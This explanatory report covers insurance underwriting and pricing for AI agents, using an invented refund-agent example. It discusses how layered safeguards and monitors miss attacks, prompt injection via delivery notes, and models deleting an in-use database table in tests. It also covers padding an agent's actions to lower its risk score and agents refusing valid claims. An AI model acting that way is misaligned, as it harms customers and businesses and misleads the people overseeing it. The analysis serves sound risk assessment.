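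Relying too heavily on the rules would also be a mistake. Only seven dangerous actions got past both the rules and the judge in the table, so the true combined miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. On unfamiliar cloud tasks, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. On another team's set of risky commands, the rules' misses overlapped much more with the judges'. Nobody adapted attacks to beat both layers, as a determined attacker would. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but notes that this doesn't establish independence.

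The results also depended on how Yang counted referrals. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The lower figure is fair only if a reviewer is available and makes the right decision.

For the refund agent, these results favour combining fixed rules with one language model before paying for a second model.

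*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied seven safeguards around chatbots, not agents, using old open models. Attackers got past the combined safeguards more often than expected from testing each one separately. How well a safeguard worked also depended on the attack. The best one cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget still got through 19% of the time.

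False alarms accumulate in the opposite way to misses, because any one layer can block a legitimate request. If three layers each wrongly deny 4% of requests and do so independently, together they deny

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

Overlap helps the retailer here, because the total would stay at 4% if all three layers flagged the same requests. But Alotaibi and Ahmed found that measuring safeguards separately also underestimated false alarms. Based on the separate measurements, the seven safeguards together would have refused 60% of harmless test requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

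## Auditing and underwriting an agent deployment

Testing safeguards separately can mislead, so an insurer needs evidence about the whole refund agent as the retailer runs it. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to accept the risk, and on what terms. Suppose the retailer applies for the policy described earlier, with a $10,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit. Under the procedure Trout and colleagues recommend, the insurer would start with a questionnaire and documents, then test the agent and audit the controls around it. It would offer cover on conditions and keep checking during the policy that the retailer meets them.

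### From questionnaire to offer

In the questionnaire, Trout and colleagues would ask whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people oversee it and how open-ended its task is. They would also ask who is responsible for AI risk at the company, what power that person has and how much they understand.

One test of understanding is the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of the three abilities in the "lethal trifecta" described earlier and counts making important changes as communicating externally. The refund agent breaks this rule. An insurer that rejected every agent like this would cover very few customer-service agents, so it makes more sense to ask what the retailer has done about it. Good answers would include paying refunds only to the original card and sending emails only from fixed templates.

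Trout and colleagues say that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, through misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation, but they give no figures. Truthful answers can also mislead. A retailer might answer "yes" when asked whether it limits refunds, even if the limit appears only in the model's instructions.

Underwriters may also be too trusting. In surveys the paper cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and different questions, so comparing them gives only weak evidence.

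The underwriter can check an answer in the later stages. This invented example traces the retailer's claim that it caps refunds at $20,000 a day.

| Stage | What the underwriter learns |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The retailer says it has a daily cap |
| Documents | The payment service's settings show a cap of $20,000 |
| Technical test | In a copy of the system, 100 refunds of $199 succeed and the next one fails |
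| Audit | Past statements show no day above $20,000, but two employees can raise the cap alone |
| Condition of cover | The retailer must tell the insurer before raising the cap |
| Check during the policy | The statement for 27 December shows $31,000 in refunds |

Somebody had raised the cap to handle the rush of returns after Christmas. All the earlier evidence was accurate, but it described the agent before the change.

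#### Four kinds of test

Trout and colleagues recommend four kinds of test, including benchmarks, performance evaluations and red teaming. Benchmarks compare the agent with others on standard tasks. They help an underwriter sort applications but provide little information about this retailer. A performance evaluation measures how often the agent makes mistakes on the sort of requests it will receive. Red teaming tests the agent with deliberate attacks.

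The fourth kind, chaos testing, introduces faults on purpose. For the refund agent, the tester might make the courier's server report every parcel as lost. A well-designed system would detect the sudden jump in lost parcels and pause rather than start paying refunds.

Testers learn more if they can see the agent's settings and records as well as its public chat window. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward that access with lower premiums. But the retailer may be unable to grant access because the agent provider operates the harness. A retailer that expects to buy insurance should include the right to test in its contract with the provider.

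#### Evidence from each control

The underwriter can ask for the following evidence about the controls in earlier sections.

| Control | Evidence to request | What to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Static assessment | Tools, permissions, signed list of approved files and every scan result | The list matches the agent now running |
| Adversarial testing | Distinct attacks, number of runs, successes and later fixes | Someone other than the provider chose the attacks |
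| Authentication and authorisation | The agent's identity, token lifetimes, limits and who changed them | A refund above the limit fails |
| Monitoring | Results on known bad refunds, false alarms and response times | Somebody answers an alarm on a Saturday night |
| Execution trace | A sample of records and the copies kept outside the harness | The sample matches the card processor's statement |
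| Deposit | Its size, owner and withdrawal terms | Other customers can't empty it first |

The underwriter should also ask about near misses, meaning events that could have caused a loss but were stopped in time. If the monitor paused the agent after eleven bad refunds, the loss might never lead to a claim, but the same fault could cost far more next time. The underwriter shouldn't penalise the retailer simply for reporting near misses, because a company that reports none may not be looking for them.

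Trout and colleagues suggest auditing in two rounds, with time between them for repairs. In the refund agent's case, auditors might find in the first round that one employee can raise the cap alone. If the retailer then requires a second person's approval, it gets the original terms. Otherwise, the insurer could charge a higher premium or refuse to renew the policy.

### Checks during the policy

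How often the insurer checks determines how long a new weakness can go unnoticed. If a weakness appears at a random time and the next check is certain to find it, annual checks leave it in place for six months on average. Quarterly checks reduce the average to about six and a half weeks, which is still long enough for a serious loss.

Checking whenever something important changes would be quicker. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposes a list of such changes in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. For the refund agent, the list would include a new model version, edited instructions, a new tool, a higher refund limit, a large rise in the number of customers, and a near miss.

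AIUC prefers to retest only the parts of a system that a change affects, provided the company can show that the rest is unaffected. If the retailer replaced its courier, for example, the tester could inspect the new connection and rerun the attacks hidden in delivery notes. A new model version could affect almost everything the agent does, so running only a few targeted tests would be hard to justify.

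Trout and colleagues hope that model providers will eventually send usage data directly to insurers. The data could show which model version a customer uses, which tools its agent requests and whether the customer has turned off the provider's content filter. Cyber insurers already get similar information from cloud companies, and they can scan an applicant's internet-facing systems in minutes.

This would cost little, and the retailer would find it hard to falsify. However, a request for a $5,000 refund would look alarming in the provider's data even if the harness refused it. The insurer would still need the card processor's records to know what the retailer paid.

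### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

Insurers could save effort by accepting an audit that the agent provider has already had. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms offer AI assurance in the UK alone, but say that few if any are certified by the national accreditation service. If auditors followed a common standard, the underwriter would at least know what they were supposed to check. Trout and colleagues compare four standards.

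| Standard | Main subject | Certificate available? | Pass marks for tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Yes | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | General guidance on AI risk | No | No |
| STAR for AI | Security of systems built on language models | Yes | No |
| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents | Yes | Yes |

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The 15 July 2026 release, which AIUC attached to its response, has 51 active requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

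Those requirements contain 184 individual controls, not the 130 that some summaries give. The text introduces 118 of them with "should" and 66 with "may". Counts also differ because people use the word "control" for different things. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 "controls" for the January 2026 version, a figure close to the number of requirements.

The distinction between "should" and "may" matters a great deal for the refund agent. AIUC describes some optional controls as "supplemental", and a few whole requirements are optional, including the one to flag high-risk outputs for human review.

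| Area | Controls the company "should" have | Controls it "may" have |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Tool calls restricted to approved functions | Signed components and alerts when a tool's definition changes |
| Identity | Authentication of whoever calls the agent | A separate, verifiable identity for each agent |
| Payments | Rate limits and transaction caps | Human approval of sensitive actions |
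| Records | Logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls | Full details of each tool call, and protection against tampering |

AIUC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence that this risk is controlled includes the agent's permitted tools, its limits, its records and a test in which someone tries to make it exceed its authority. Human approval is supplemental, so a certified agent could pay every refund without it. The agent could also keep logs that an intruder could rewrite. Its spending limits might still make it a reasonable risk, but an underwriter can't tell from the certificate whether it has human approval or tamper-proof logs.

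#### Who does the auditing and testing

AIUC accredits outside auditors, who assess the controls. AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. Auditors describe their work differently, so an underwriter should ask what the auditor examined. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

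The standard requires outside testing at least every three months for attacks, harmful or out-of-scope answers, made-up answers and unsafe tool calls. According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent, certification takes roughly four to ten weeks and lasts twelve months, provided the quarterly tests continue.

Trout and colleagues say that an agent must reach certain scores to be certified under AIUC-1, but this is hard to check because the July text gives no such scores. For tool calls, it specifies qualified testers, a defined method, quarterly tests and a record of results and repairs. An insurer needs the test results because an agent that barely passed would hold the same certificate as one that resisted every attack.

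#### What happens when something changes

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a twelve-month certificate may be based on an audit against a version several revisions old. AIUC suggests that assurance records name the version of the criteria used, and an underwriter should look for that version in the records.

Changes to the agent are a bigger concern. Under the standard, the company decides which changes need formal approval and tests changes before deploying them. Examples in the standard include choosing a new model, adding or removing guardrails, and making changes that move test performance by about 10%. The standard doesn't name payment limits, although AIUC's list for the Financial Stability Board includes changes to "transaction authority". An insurer shouldn't assume that raising the refund limit from $500 to $5,000 would prompt a new assessment, and should require one in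 the policy.

The certificate may not cover the retailer's version of the agent. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to submit, including which tools and data flows. AIUC agrees that a provider-level certificate doesn't prove that a customer has configured the system safely. If the agent provider certified a version without the courier's server, its certificate wouldn't show whether the retailer's agent resists attacks through delivery notes.

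### When the certifier also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and received inflated ratings. Agent vendors also choose their own auditors, so auditors have a reason to be quick and lenient.

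Zeltser reports the founders' reply that the insurance business creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This argument is reasonable, and ordinary certifiers lack that incentive to be rigorous. But the incentive applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

Suppose a company earns $30,000 from certifying a weak agent that has a 10% chance each year of causing a $500,000 insured loss (all these figures are invented). If the company bears the whole loss, certifying the agent costs it an average of $50,000 a year, so it should refuse. If other insurers bear 90% of the loss, the company's average cost falls to $5,000 a year and it profits from certifying the agent. Any insurer relying on AIUC's certificates should therefore ask how much of the risk AIUC keeps.

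The same conflict affects *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A note discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, though the title page lists four. Trout and colleagues say they judged all four standards by the same criteria, using the published texts, and they acknowledge that AIUC-1 is burdensome and keeps changing. But they recommend that insurers reward companies for adopting robust standards and require frequent tests, and AIUC sells both a standard and the tests.

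Other apparently independent support needs checking. The Cloud Security Alliance calls AIUC-1 an "independent standard", but Sensiba says the alliance helped develop it.

An insurer can still use the test results while judging the risk for itself, and can pay another firm to repeat a sample of the attacks. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If every insurer accepted the same tests, they would all miss any weakness that those tests missed.

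### Whether insurers' requirements reduce losses

An insurer's requirement reduces losses only if the control works and the policyholder adopts it because the insurer asked. Nobody has enough insurance claims involving AI agents to test either condition, so the best available evidence comes from cyber insurance.

#### Which controls go with fewer claims

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched the insurance broker's cyber claims records with companies' answers to questionnaires of hundreds of questions. Automated hardening, which uses software to apply secure settings and switch off unneeded features, had the strongest link with fewer successful attacks "by a wide margin". Insurance Business' *Key controls linked to decreased risk of cyber incidents* lists the other four controls in the top five as control of privileged accounts, detection on individual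 devices, logging and monitoring, and patching.

Independent research partly supports this. *A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024), which combined academic studies with industry reports, found that the most effective measure was reducing the number of systems attackers can reach, followed by patching software promptly. Companies that had moved to cloud email or avoided certain providers of remote-access software also made fewer insurance claims. Insurers can often check both from outside the company, without relying on a questionnaire.

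The closest equivalents for the refund agent are removing permissions it doesn't need and enforcing its limits in software. This fits the evidence from attack tests, where hard limits worked better than defences that relied on the model. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because removing unused features from a server doesn't stop anyone from talking an agent into an undeserved refund.

Companies that use a control may also have fewer claims for reasons other than the control. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports a later Marsh study in which companies that rehearsed their response to attacks were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsal could have kept some incidents from becoming serious, but companies that rehearse are probably more careful in other ways too, so the effect of rehearsal itself could be smaller than 13%.

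Wrong answers distort the results in the opposite direction. Suppose 500 companies have a control and a 2% yearly chance of an incident, and another 500 lack it and have a 4% chance (invented figures). If 100 of the companies without the control say they have it, 14 incidents can be expected among the 600 companies that answer "yes", a rate of 2.3%. The control will seem to cut incidents by 42%, when it really cuts them by half.

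A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how well a company uses a control. Marsh's analysts concluded that the quality of implementation may matter as much as having the control (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*, 2025). That supports testing the refund agent's monitor with known bad refunds instead of just asking whether one exists.

#### Whether the insurer made the difference

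Trout and colleagues argue that good insurers reduce losses. Among the twenty largest US cyber insurance groups, the best quarter of insurers had loss ratios (claims and some legal costs as a share of premiums) that were 29% below the market's on average. When ransomware surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers grew from 53 to 74 percentage points. They believe that selecting clients carefully and requiring controls explains part of the difference.

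This is weak evidence. The comparison ranks insurers by their loss ratios, so the best quarter, only five of the twenty groups, would look better than the rest even if the differences were entirely luck. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more. If claims stay at $60 and the premium rises from $100 to $150, the ratio falls from 60% to 40% even though the insurer has prevented no attacks. Rejecting risky applicants also improves an insurer's results, but the rejected companies still suffer losses.

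The paper also cites a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by about 250% across the economy. This is more direct evidence because it measures losses instead of insurers' profits. But insured companies may have been safer to begin with, or may have become less attractive targets for other reasons.

Many scholars doubt that cyber insurance improves security much. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this and give one reason: criminals may attack more often when they expect an insurer to pay. This problem could be smaller for the refund agent's ordinary mistakes, which involve no criminal, but it could still affect theft if thieves learned that insured retailers didn't investigate small losses.

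### Electrical safety and anaesthesia

Trout and colleagues also point to older industries. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. UL wrote standards and tested products, and insurers came to use its mark as an informal test of whether to accept the equipment. In 1996, UL published a standard for devices that detect dangerous sparking in household wiring. The US electrical code began to require the devices in 1999.

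Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27%, from about 63,000 in 1996 to 46,000 in 2019. It's unclear how much the devices contributed, because the figures include homes without them, and wiring and appliances changed over the same period. Insurers founded UL but no longer fund it, so it's also unclear how much credit insurers deserve for its later standards.

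The second precedent is closer to what insurers of agents might do. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect and study closed (resolved) claims. They used the findings to recommend safer practices, and doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance.

Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues say that many people regard the project as a major cause of the improvement. This is plausible because the project identified specific dangers and rewarded doctors for avoiding them. But equipment and training also changed during those decades, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the project. The share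 of severe claims could also have fallen partly because patients made more claims for minor injuries.

An insurer of AI agents could get better evidence of whether a requirement works by introducing it gradually. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers and wants to know whether testing every update before release prevents bad weekends. It could require the tests from a randomly chosen half this year and from the rest next year. If each retailer has a bad weekend once in fifty years on average, the insurer would expect only about ten a year in each half without the requirement. Even if testing prevented half of them, the effect would be hard to distinguish from luck after one year. The insurer would also have to count smaller losses and near misses, or pool its records with other insurers, as the anaesthesia project did. Cyber insurers didn't form a data-sharing group, CyberAcuView, until 2021.

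## Setting the premium and deciding which controls pay for themselves

Once the insurer decides to cover the refund agent, it sets a premium based on what it has learned. The premium also affects which controls the retailer buys, because a control can pay for itself partly by lowering the premium.

### From expected loss to premium

Suppose the agent pays 100 wrongful refunds a year at $300 each, and has a 1% chance each year of a data leak that would cost $2 million. (These invented figures replace the earlier ones.) The expected loss is

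100 × $300 + 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $50,000

If 35% of the premium goes to the insurer's expenses and profit, the other 65% has to cover the claims:

premium = $50,000 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ $76,900

Suppose the retailer adds controls that halve the refund losses and cut the chance of a leak by 40%. The expected loss falls to $15,000 + $12,000 = $27,000, and the premium to about $41,500. If the controls cost $30,000 a year, the retailer saves $5,400 a year after paying for them.

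An insurer with simpler pricing might give every customer with these controls a flat 25% discount. The retailer's premium would then fall only to $57,700, and it would lose $10,800 a year by adopting the controls.

Both calculations assume that the policy pays for every loss in full. With a $10,000 deductible per event, the retailer bears all the wrongful refunds and the insurer covers only the leak. The table assumes a limit high enough to cover the whole leak, and leaves out the retailer's $10,000 share of it because that amount hardly affects the result.

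| Policy and pricing | Premium without controls | Premium with controls | Premium saved | Retailer's own losses saved | Gain after paying for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, priced by risk | $76,900 | $41,500 | $35,400 | $0 | $5,400 |
| Full cover, flat discount | $76,900 | $57,700 | $19,200 | $0 | −$10,800 |
| Deductible, priced by risk | $30,600 | $18,400 | $12,200 | $15,000 | −$2,800 |
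| Deductible, flat discount | $30,600 | $23,000 | $7,700 | $15,000 | −$7,300 |

In the third row, the controls save $27,200, of which only $12,200 comes from the lower premium. The total saving is still slightly less than the controls cost. Preventing a dollar of refund losses saves only that dollar with the deductible, whereas with full cover it saves $1.54 in premium, because the insurer adds its expenses and profit.

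The retailer should still prefer the deductible. Without the controls, its premium and expected uninsured losses come to about $60,700 a year with the deductible, compared with $76,900 for full cover.

The retailer should also judge each control separately. Suppose $4,000 of the $30,000 pays for fixed email templates, which produce the entire reduction in leaks, and $26,000 pays for staff to review doubtful refunds. With the deductible and risk-based pricing, the templates save $12,200 and the reviewers save $15,000. The retailer should buy the templates and do without most of the reviewing.

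The retailer might sensibly pay more for the templates than they save on average if a leak could bankrupt it. Under the earlier policy's $500,000 limit, it would have to pay $1.5 million itself after a leak.

### Where the insurer gets its numbers

Trout and colleagues propose a formula of the same kind:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

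For the refunds, the product of the first three terms is $300 × 0.001 × 100,000 actions = $30,000. The other terms adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry, and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once.

Insurers can estimate severity from incident records or from the cost of similar mistakes by people, since a leak costs much the same whether a person or an agent causes it. Adversarial testing can suggest how bad the worst case might be, and insurers can estimate the probability of a mistake from the performance evaluations described earlier.

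Trout and colleagues would measure exposure by how much the customer uses AI, because revenue and headcount are crude substitutes. If the refund agent's workload doubles, its wrongful refunds will probably double too, even if the retailer's revenue barely changes. Trout and colleagues report anecdotally that usage often jumps when a company moves from a pilot to everyday use.

The formula makes it easy to count a safeguard twice. If the insurer tests the agent with its monitor switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects the monitor. A further discount for having a monitor would make the premium too low.

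### How large a discount to give

Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance discounts of up to 25% for companies with strong security, such as multi-factor login and reliable backups. They also cite nuclear insurance premiums that differ by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Both figures are maximums from other industries, so neither is evidence of what an agent's controls are worth. In the invented example, the controls cut the expected loss by 46%, which would justify a larger discount than either.

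But an insurer may reasonably doubt that the controls work. Suppose it thinks there is a 54% chance that they work as claimed and that otherwise they do nothing. The expected reduction is then 0.54 times the claimed 46%, or about 25%, and the flat discount is fair. Evidence that convinced the insurer the controls work would lower the full-cover premium by another $16,200 a year, so the retailer could spend a good deal on independent testing.

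A flat discount also lowers the premium as much for a weak control as for a strong one. Trout and colleagues want premiums to reflect the difference between defences such as CaMeL, which separates the user's instructions from the data the agent reads, and those that only try to recognise suspicious text.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

Insurers normally estimate next year's losses from past claims, which works well if the risk changes slowly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. A past claim may involve an agent with a different model, different tools and much less authority than the one being insured.

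Frequent changes also leave little data about each version. Suppose the refund agent's provider changes the model every quarter. Each version would issue about 25 wrongful refunds, and chance could easily make an estimate based on 25 events wrong by 40%. Using a year's data would reduce that error to about 20%, but it would combine four versions of the agent. The frequency of leaks is even harder to estimate, because an insurer with 1,000 such retailers would expect only ten leaks a year.

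#### Incidents per unit of use

An insurer could try to adjust old claims data for improvements in the technology, but the 80% fall in incidents per unit of use mentioned earlier isn't a reliable enough estimate for this.

Trout and colleagues combined four measures of incidents: reports in a public database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. To measure usage, they combined the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models processed, and companies' spending on access to models, which they counted twice. They scaled each series to its 2023 value where they had one and averaged the results. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to about 20% of its starting value.

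When Trout and colleagues removed any one series, the ratio was between 11% and 31%. When they removed two, it still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception was removing both the public database and the lawsuits, which made the ratio rise sharply. They attribute this to missing 2023 data in the companies' disclosures, which is plausible. But the estimated fall then depends heavily on press reports and lawsuits, and they suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine.

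Their only comparison within one company shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Better detection may have hidden some of the improvement, and one year is a short period.

The choice greatly affects the premium. Suppose an insurer counted 100 wrongful refunds in 2023 and assumed they would fall 80% by 2025. It would expect 20 refunds and charge $40,000 for full cover, including the leak. If refunds fell by only 12%, claims would average about $46,400, more than the premium.

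The indices also combine harm that occurred with harm that companies prevented, mostly reflect consumers' use of chatbots, and don't measure losses in dollars. Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and call their conclusion directional. Their conclusion gives an insurer a reason to charge by usage but doesn't provide a number for the formula.

### Pricing from execution traces

Xu and colleagues estimate losses from what an agent does on each task. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, works as follows.

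1. Software sorts each tool call into a class, such as reading, sending a message or making a payment.
2. It scores the call by multiplying its irreversibility, from 0 to 1, by a weighted average of four other marks. These reflect how much the action could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task, and how clearly the records would tie any harm to the agent.
3. It combines the scores into a risk R for the whole task, which is 60% of the average score plus 40% of the average among the worst fifth of calls.
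4. It converts R into a probability of failure, p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).
5. It multiplies p by the likely insured loss, given the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit. It reduces the result if the records would make the cause hard to prove.

The $60 kettle refund involves three tool calls. Looking up the order is fully reversible and scores 0. The method's default irreversibility is 0.9 for a completed payment and 0.8 for an email. With invented values for the other marks, the refund might score 0.60 and the email 0.58. The three scores then average 0.393 and the highest is 0.60, so R = 0.6 × 0.393 + 0.4 × 0.60 ≈ 0.48, and p is about 46%.

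That is absurd for an agent that makes one mistake in a thousand actions. Xu and colleagues intend users to refit the two numbers in the formula for p to each kind of work, so the default isn't a forecast for this agent. The retailer's hundred wrongful refunds a year would be enough to refit them roughly for refunds, but the retailer has no comparable record of leaks.

#### What the tests found

An initial simulation covered 25,000 tasks for four types of customer. Charging everybody the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per task, while pricing from traces reduced it to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and some financial customers were subsidized by up to $55,000.

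The simulation made this easy because it generated each trace's marks from the same hidden failure probability that determined the loss, with only a little noise added. Real traces were much less informative. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the refitted score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network, which is harder to explain, did so 68% of the time.

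Xu and colleagues also priced 1,000 real coding traces. The losses from these traces were unknown, so the researchers assigned customers to them and used rules to calculate losses. The prices were based on much of the same information as the rules, so the accuracy of the prices is only weak evidence of how well they would match real claims.

An expert reviewed 300 of these traces and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. However, the expert could see the suggestions, and rated the reasoning behind the loss as fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. The review supports the labels as sensible categories, but not the dollar amounts.

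#### When a review is worth its cost

Accurate prices did nothing to prevent losses. For that, the researchers compared three ways of choosing which of the 1,000 coding tasks to review.

| What triggers a review | Tasks reviewed | Average of the worst 5% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Any deletion, database change or payment | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| A recommendation from a panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
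| Expected savings greater than the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule cut the worst losses by 72% compared with no review, although that figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about how much loss a review prevents. The rule would work well for the refund agent. Xu and colleagues assume that reviewing a customer-support task costs $45. If a $60 refund has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a perfect review saves six cents on average. If the refund is $500 and an odd phrase in a delivery note raises the chance of error to 10%, the review saves $50 on average and is just worth doing.

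The value of controls also depends on how much the insurer charges for extreme losses. The formula in the paper is

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + λ × average of the worst 5% of losses + $50

Controls raised the share of simulated tasks worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5% when λ was 1, but lowered it from 100% to 91.6% when λ was 0. The share fell because some controls cost more than they saved.

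An insurer that sets λ too low risks collecting too little to cover its claims and administration. In simulations, premiums covered both in only 24% of periods when λ was 0.3 and in 80% when it was 1, though the higher charge also drove buyers away. The simulated insurers had no capital or reinsurance, so these figures overstate the danger, but they still show that better information about each agent can't make up for leaving extreme losses out of the premium.

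### Pricing each action against a shrinking budget

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) goes further and prices each action just before the agent takes it. The harness would handle a refund in three steps.

1. **Quote.** It compares the refund with a fixed safe default, which is to draft the refund for a person to approve. The price is an estimate of how much more the refund could cost than the default, plus a margin for error.
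2. **Bind.** If the price fits within the remaining budget, the harness sets that amount aside. Otherwise, it uses the safe default.
3. **Commit.** It pays the refund only if nothing relevant has changed since the quote.

The amount a refund uses isn't returned to the budget when the refund turns out to be harmless. In one of Chen's tests, if a customer's refunds total E, the amount set aside is 1.5 × (E − $50), or nothing if E is below $50. Suppose one customer's budget is $500. A $60 refund uses $15 of it. A second refund of $300 brings the total set aside to $465. A third refund of $300 would bring it to $915, so that request goes to a person.

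Chen proves that if the price of each action is high enough, the total set aside will cover total losses with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The proof divides the permitted 5% risk of failure among all the actions. With 100,000 actions in a year, the chance that any given price is too low must be at most one in two million. Nobody has the data to set prices that precisely, so the guarantee is useful only for a short series of actions, such as one customer's refunds in a month.

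#### Results for refunds and databases

Chen simulated five customer-service requests, including an ordinary return, a suspicious refund and an account deletion. The simulated losses included a charge for wrongly refusing a valid request. "Authority" in the table is the share of consequential actions that the agent could take, weighted by the harm each action could do.

| Control | Authority allowed | Average loss |
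|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed limit on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A budget of 700 allowed slightly more authority than the fixed limit and halved the loss. This is promising, but Chen wrote both the requests and the rules for calculating losses, and five requests can't represent a year of customers.

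The budget needed to allow half of the possible authority varied widely by job, from 289 for refunds to 6,457 for database work, about 22 times as much. The retail and airline cases, drawn from published agent traces, fell in between at 576 and 1,014. The order makes sense, since a deleted database is harder to recover than a refund, but the exact ratio depends on the prices Chen chose.

In a live test, three models worked on two database tasks. With a budget of 500, they caused no losses in 30 runs. This was almost inevitable, because the budget was too small to cover the harmful action in either task, which in one of them cost about 6,400. The result shows that the software enforces a budget, but it doesn't show whether the prices are right.

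When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, the two OpenAI models deleted an in-use table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The same policy can therefore carry different risks with different models.

The method also misses much of the refund agent's risk, because it charges nothing for reading data and Chen doesn't price privacy losses. In the invented example, the leak accounts for $20,000 of the $50,000 expected loss. The system does price emails, but a price based on the type of action would be the same for an ordinary reply and one containing another customer's records.

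### Whether simulated losses resemble real ones

Neither method has been tested against a real insurance claim. Xu and colleagues compared their categories of loss with 10,037 public security incidents, and all but one fitted at least one category. This suggests the list is fairly complete, but not that agents cause those losses at similar rates. They also collected 31 public events to check the scale of the losses, but these ranged from Air Canada's $812 to the estimated $2.3 billion that a cyberattack cost the payments company Change Healthcare, a range wide enough to fit almost any price.

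Xu and colleagues simulate losses that are far too high for the refund agent. They assume that 10% of web and support tasks go wrong, at an average cost of $13,400, or about $1,300 per task. The refund agent's expected loss, a figure invented for this example, is 50 cents per action. At the simulation's rate, 30,000 conversations a year would produce losses of around $40 million. Xu and colleagues say that their figures aren't insurance rates, and an insurer shouldn't use them as such.

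The ranking of risks is more believable than the amounts. Financial work is probably riskier than summarising documents, and an irreversible action is usually worse than a reversible one. An insurer could rank its customers by trace score and set the overall price level from actual losses.

The insurer could also test the method cheaply by predicting next quarter's wrongful refunds from this quarter's traces, then comparing the prediction with confirmed mistakes on the card processor's statement. If the scores didn't predict wrongful refunds better than a simple count of refunds, the insurer would have no reason to use them.

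### Gaming the price

Once a measure affects the premium, the retailer and its provider have a reason to improve the measure instead of the agent. Trace-economic underwriting is vulnerable to this because harmless steps lower the average score. Suppose the provider makes the agent look up the order seven more times during the kettle refund. The agent still makes the same payment, but even if the scores for the refund and the email stay the same, R falls from 0.48 to 0.31 and the estimated probability of failure falls from 46% to 24%.

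Under Xu and colleagues' pricing, the price can rise as a task becomes riskier, so a user might stop just before a dangerous action and restart at the lower price. To prevent this, they propose a clause that keeps the higher price in force after the restart.

An agent that does less can also look safer than it is. In a small test on customer-service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that low-risk traces could be failures, because the agent's rules had stopped it from acting. A refund agent that refused every valid claim, for example, would get a good risk score. Chen's charge for wrongful refusals reduces this problem, but someone first has to identify which refusals were wrongful.

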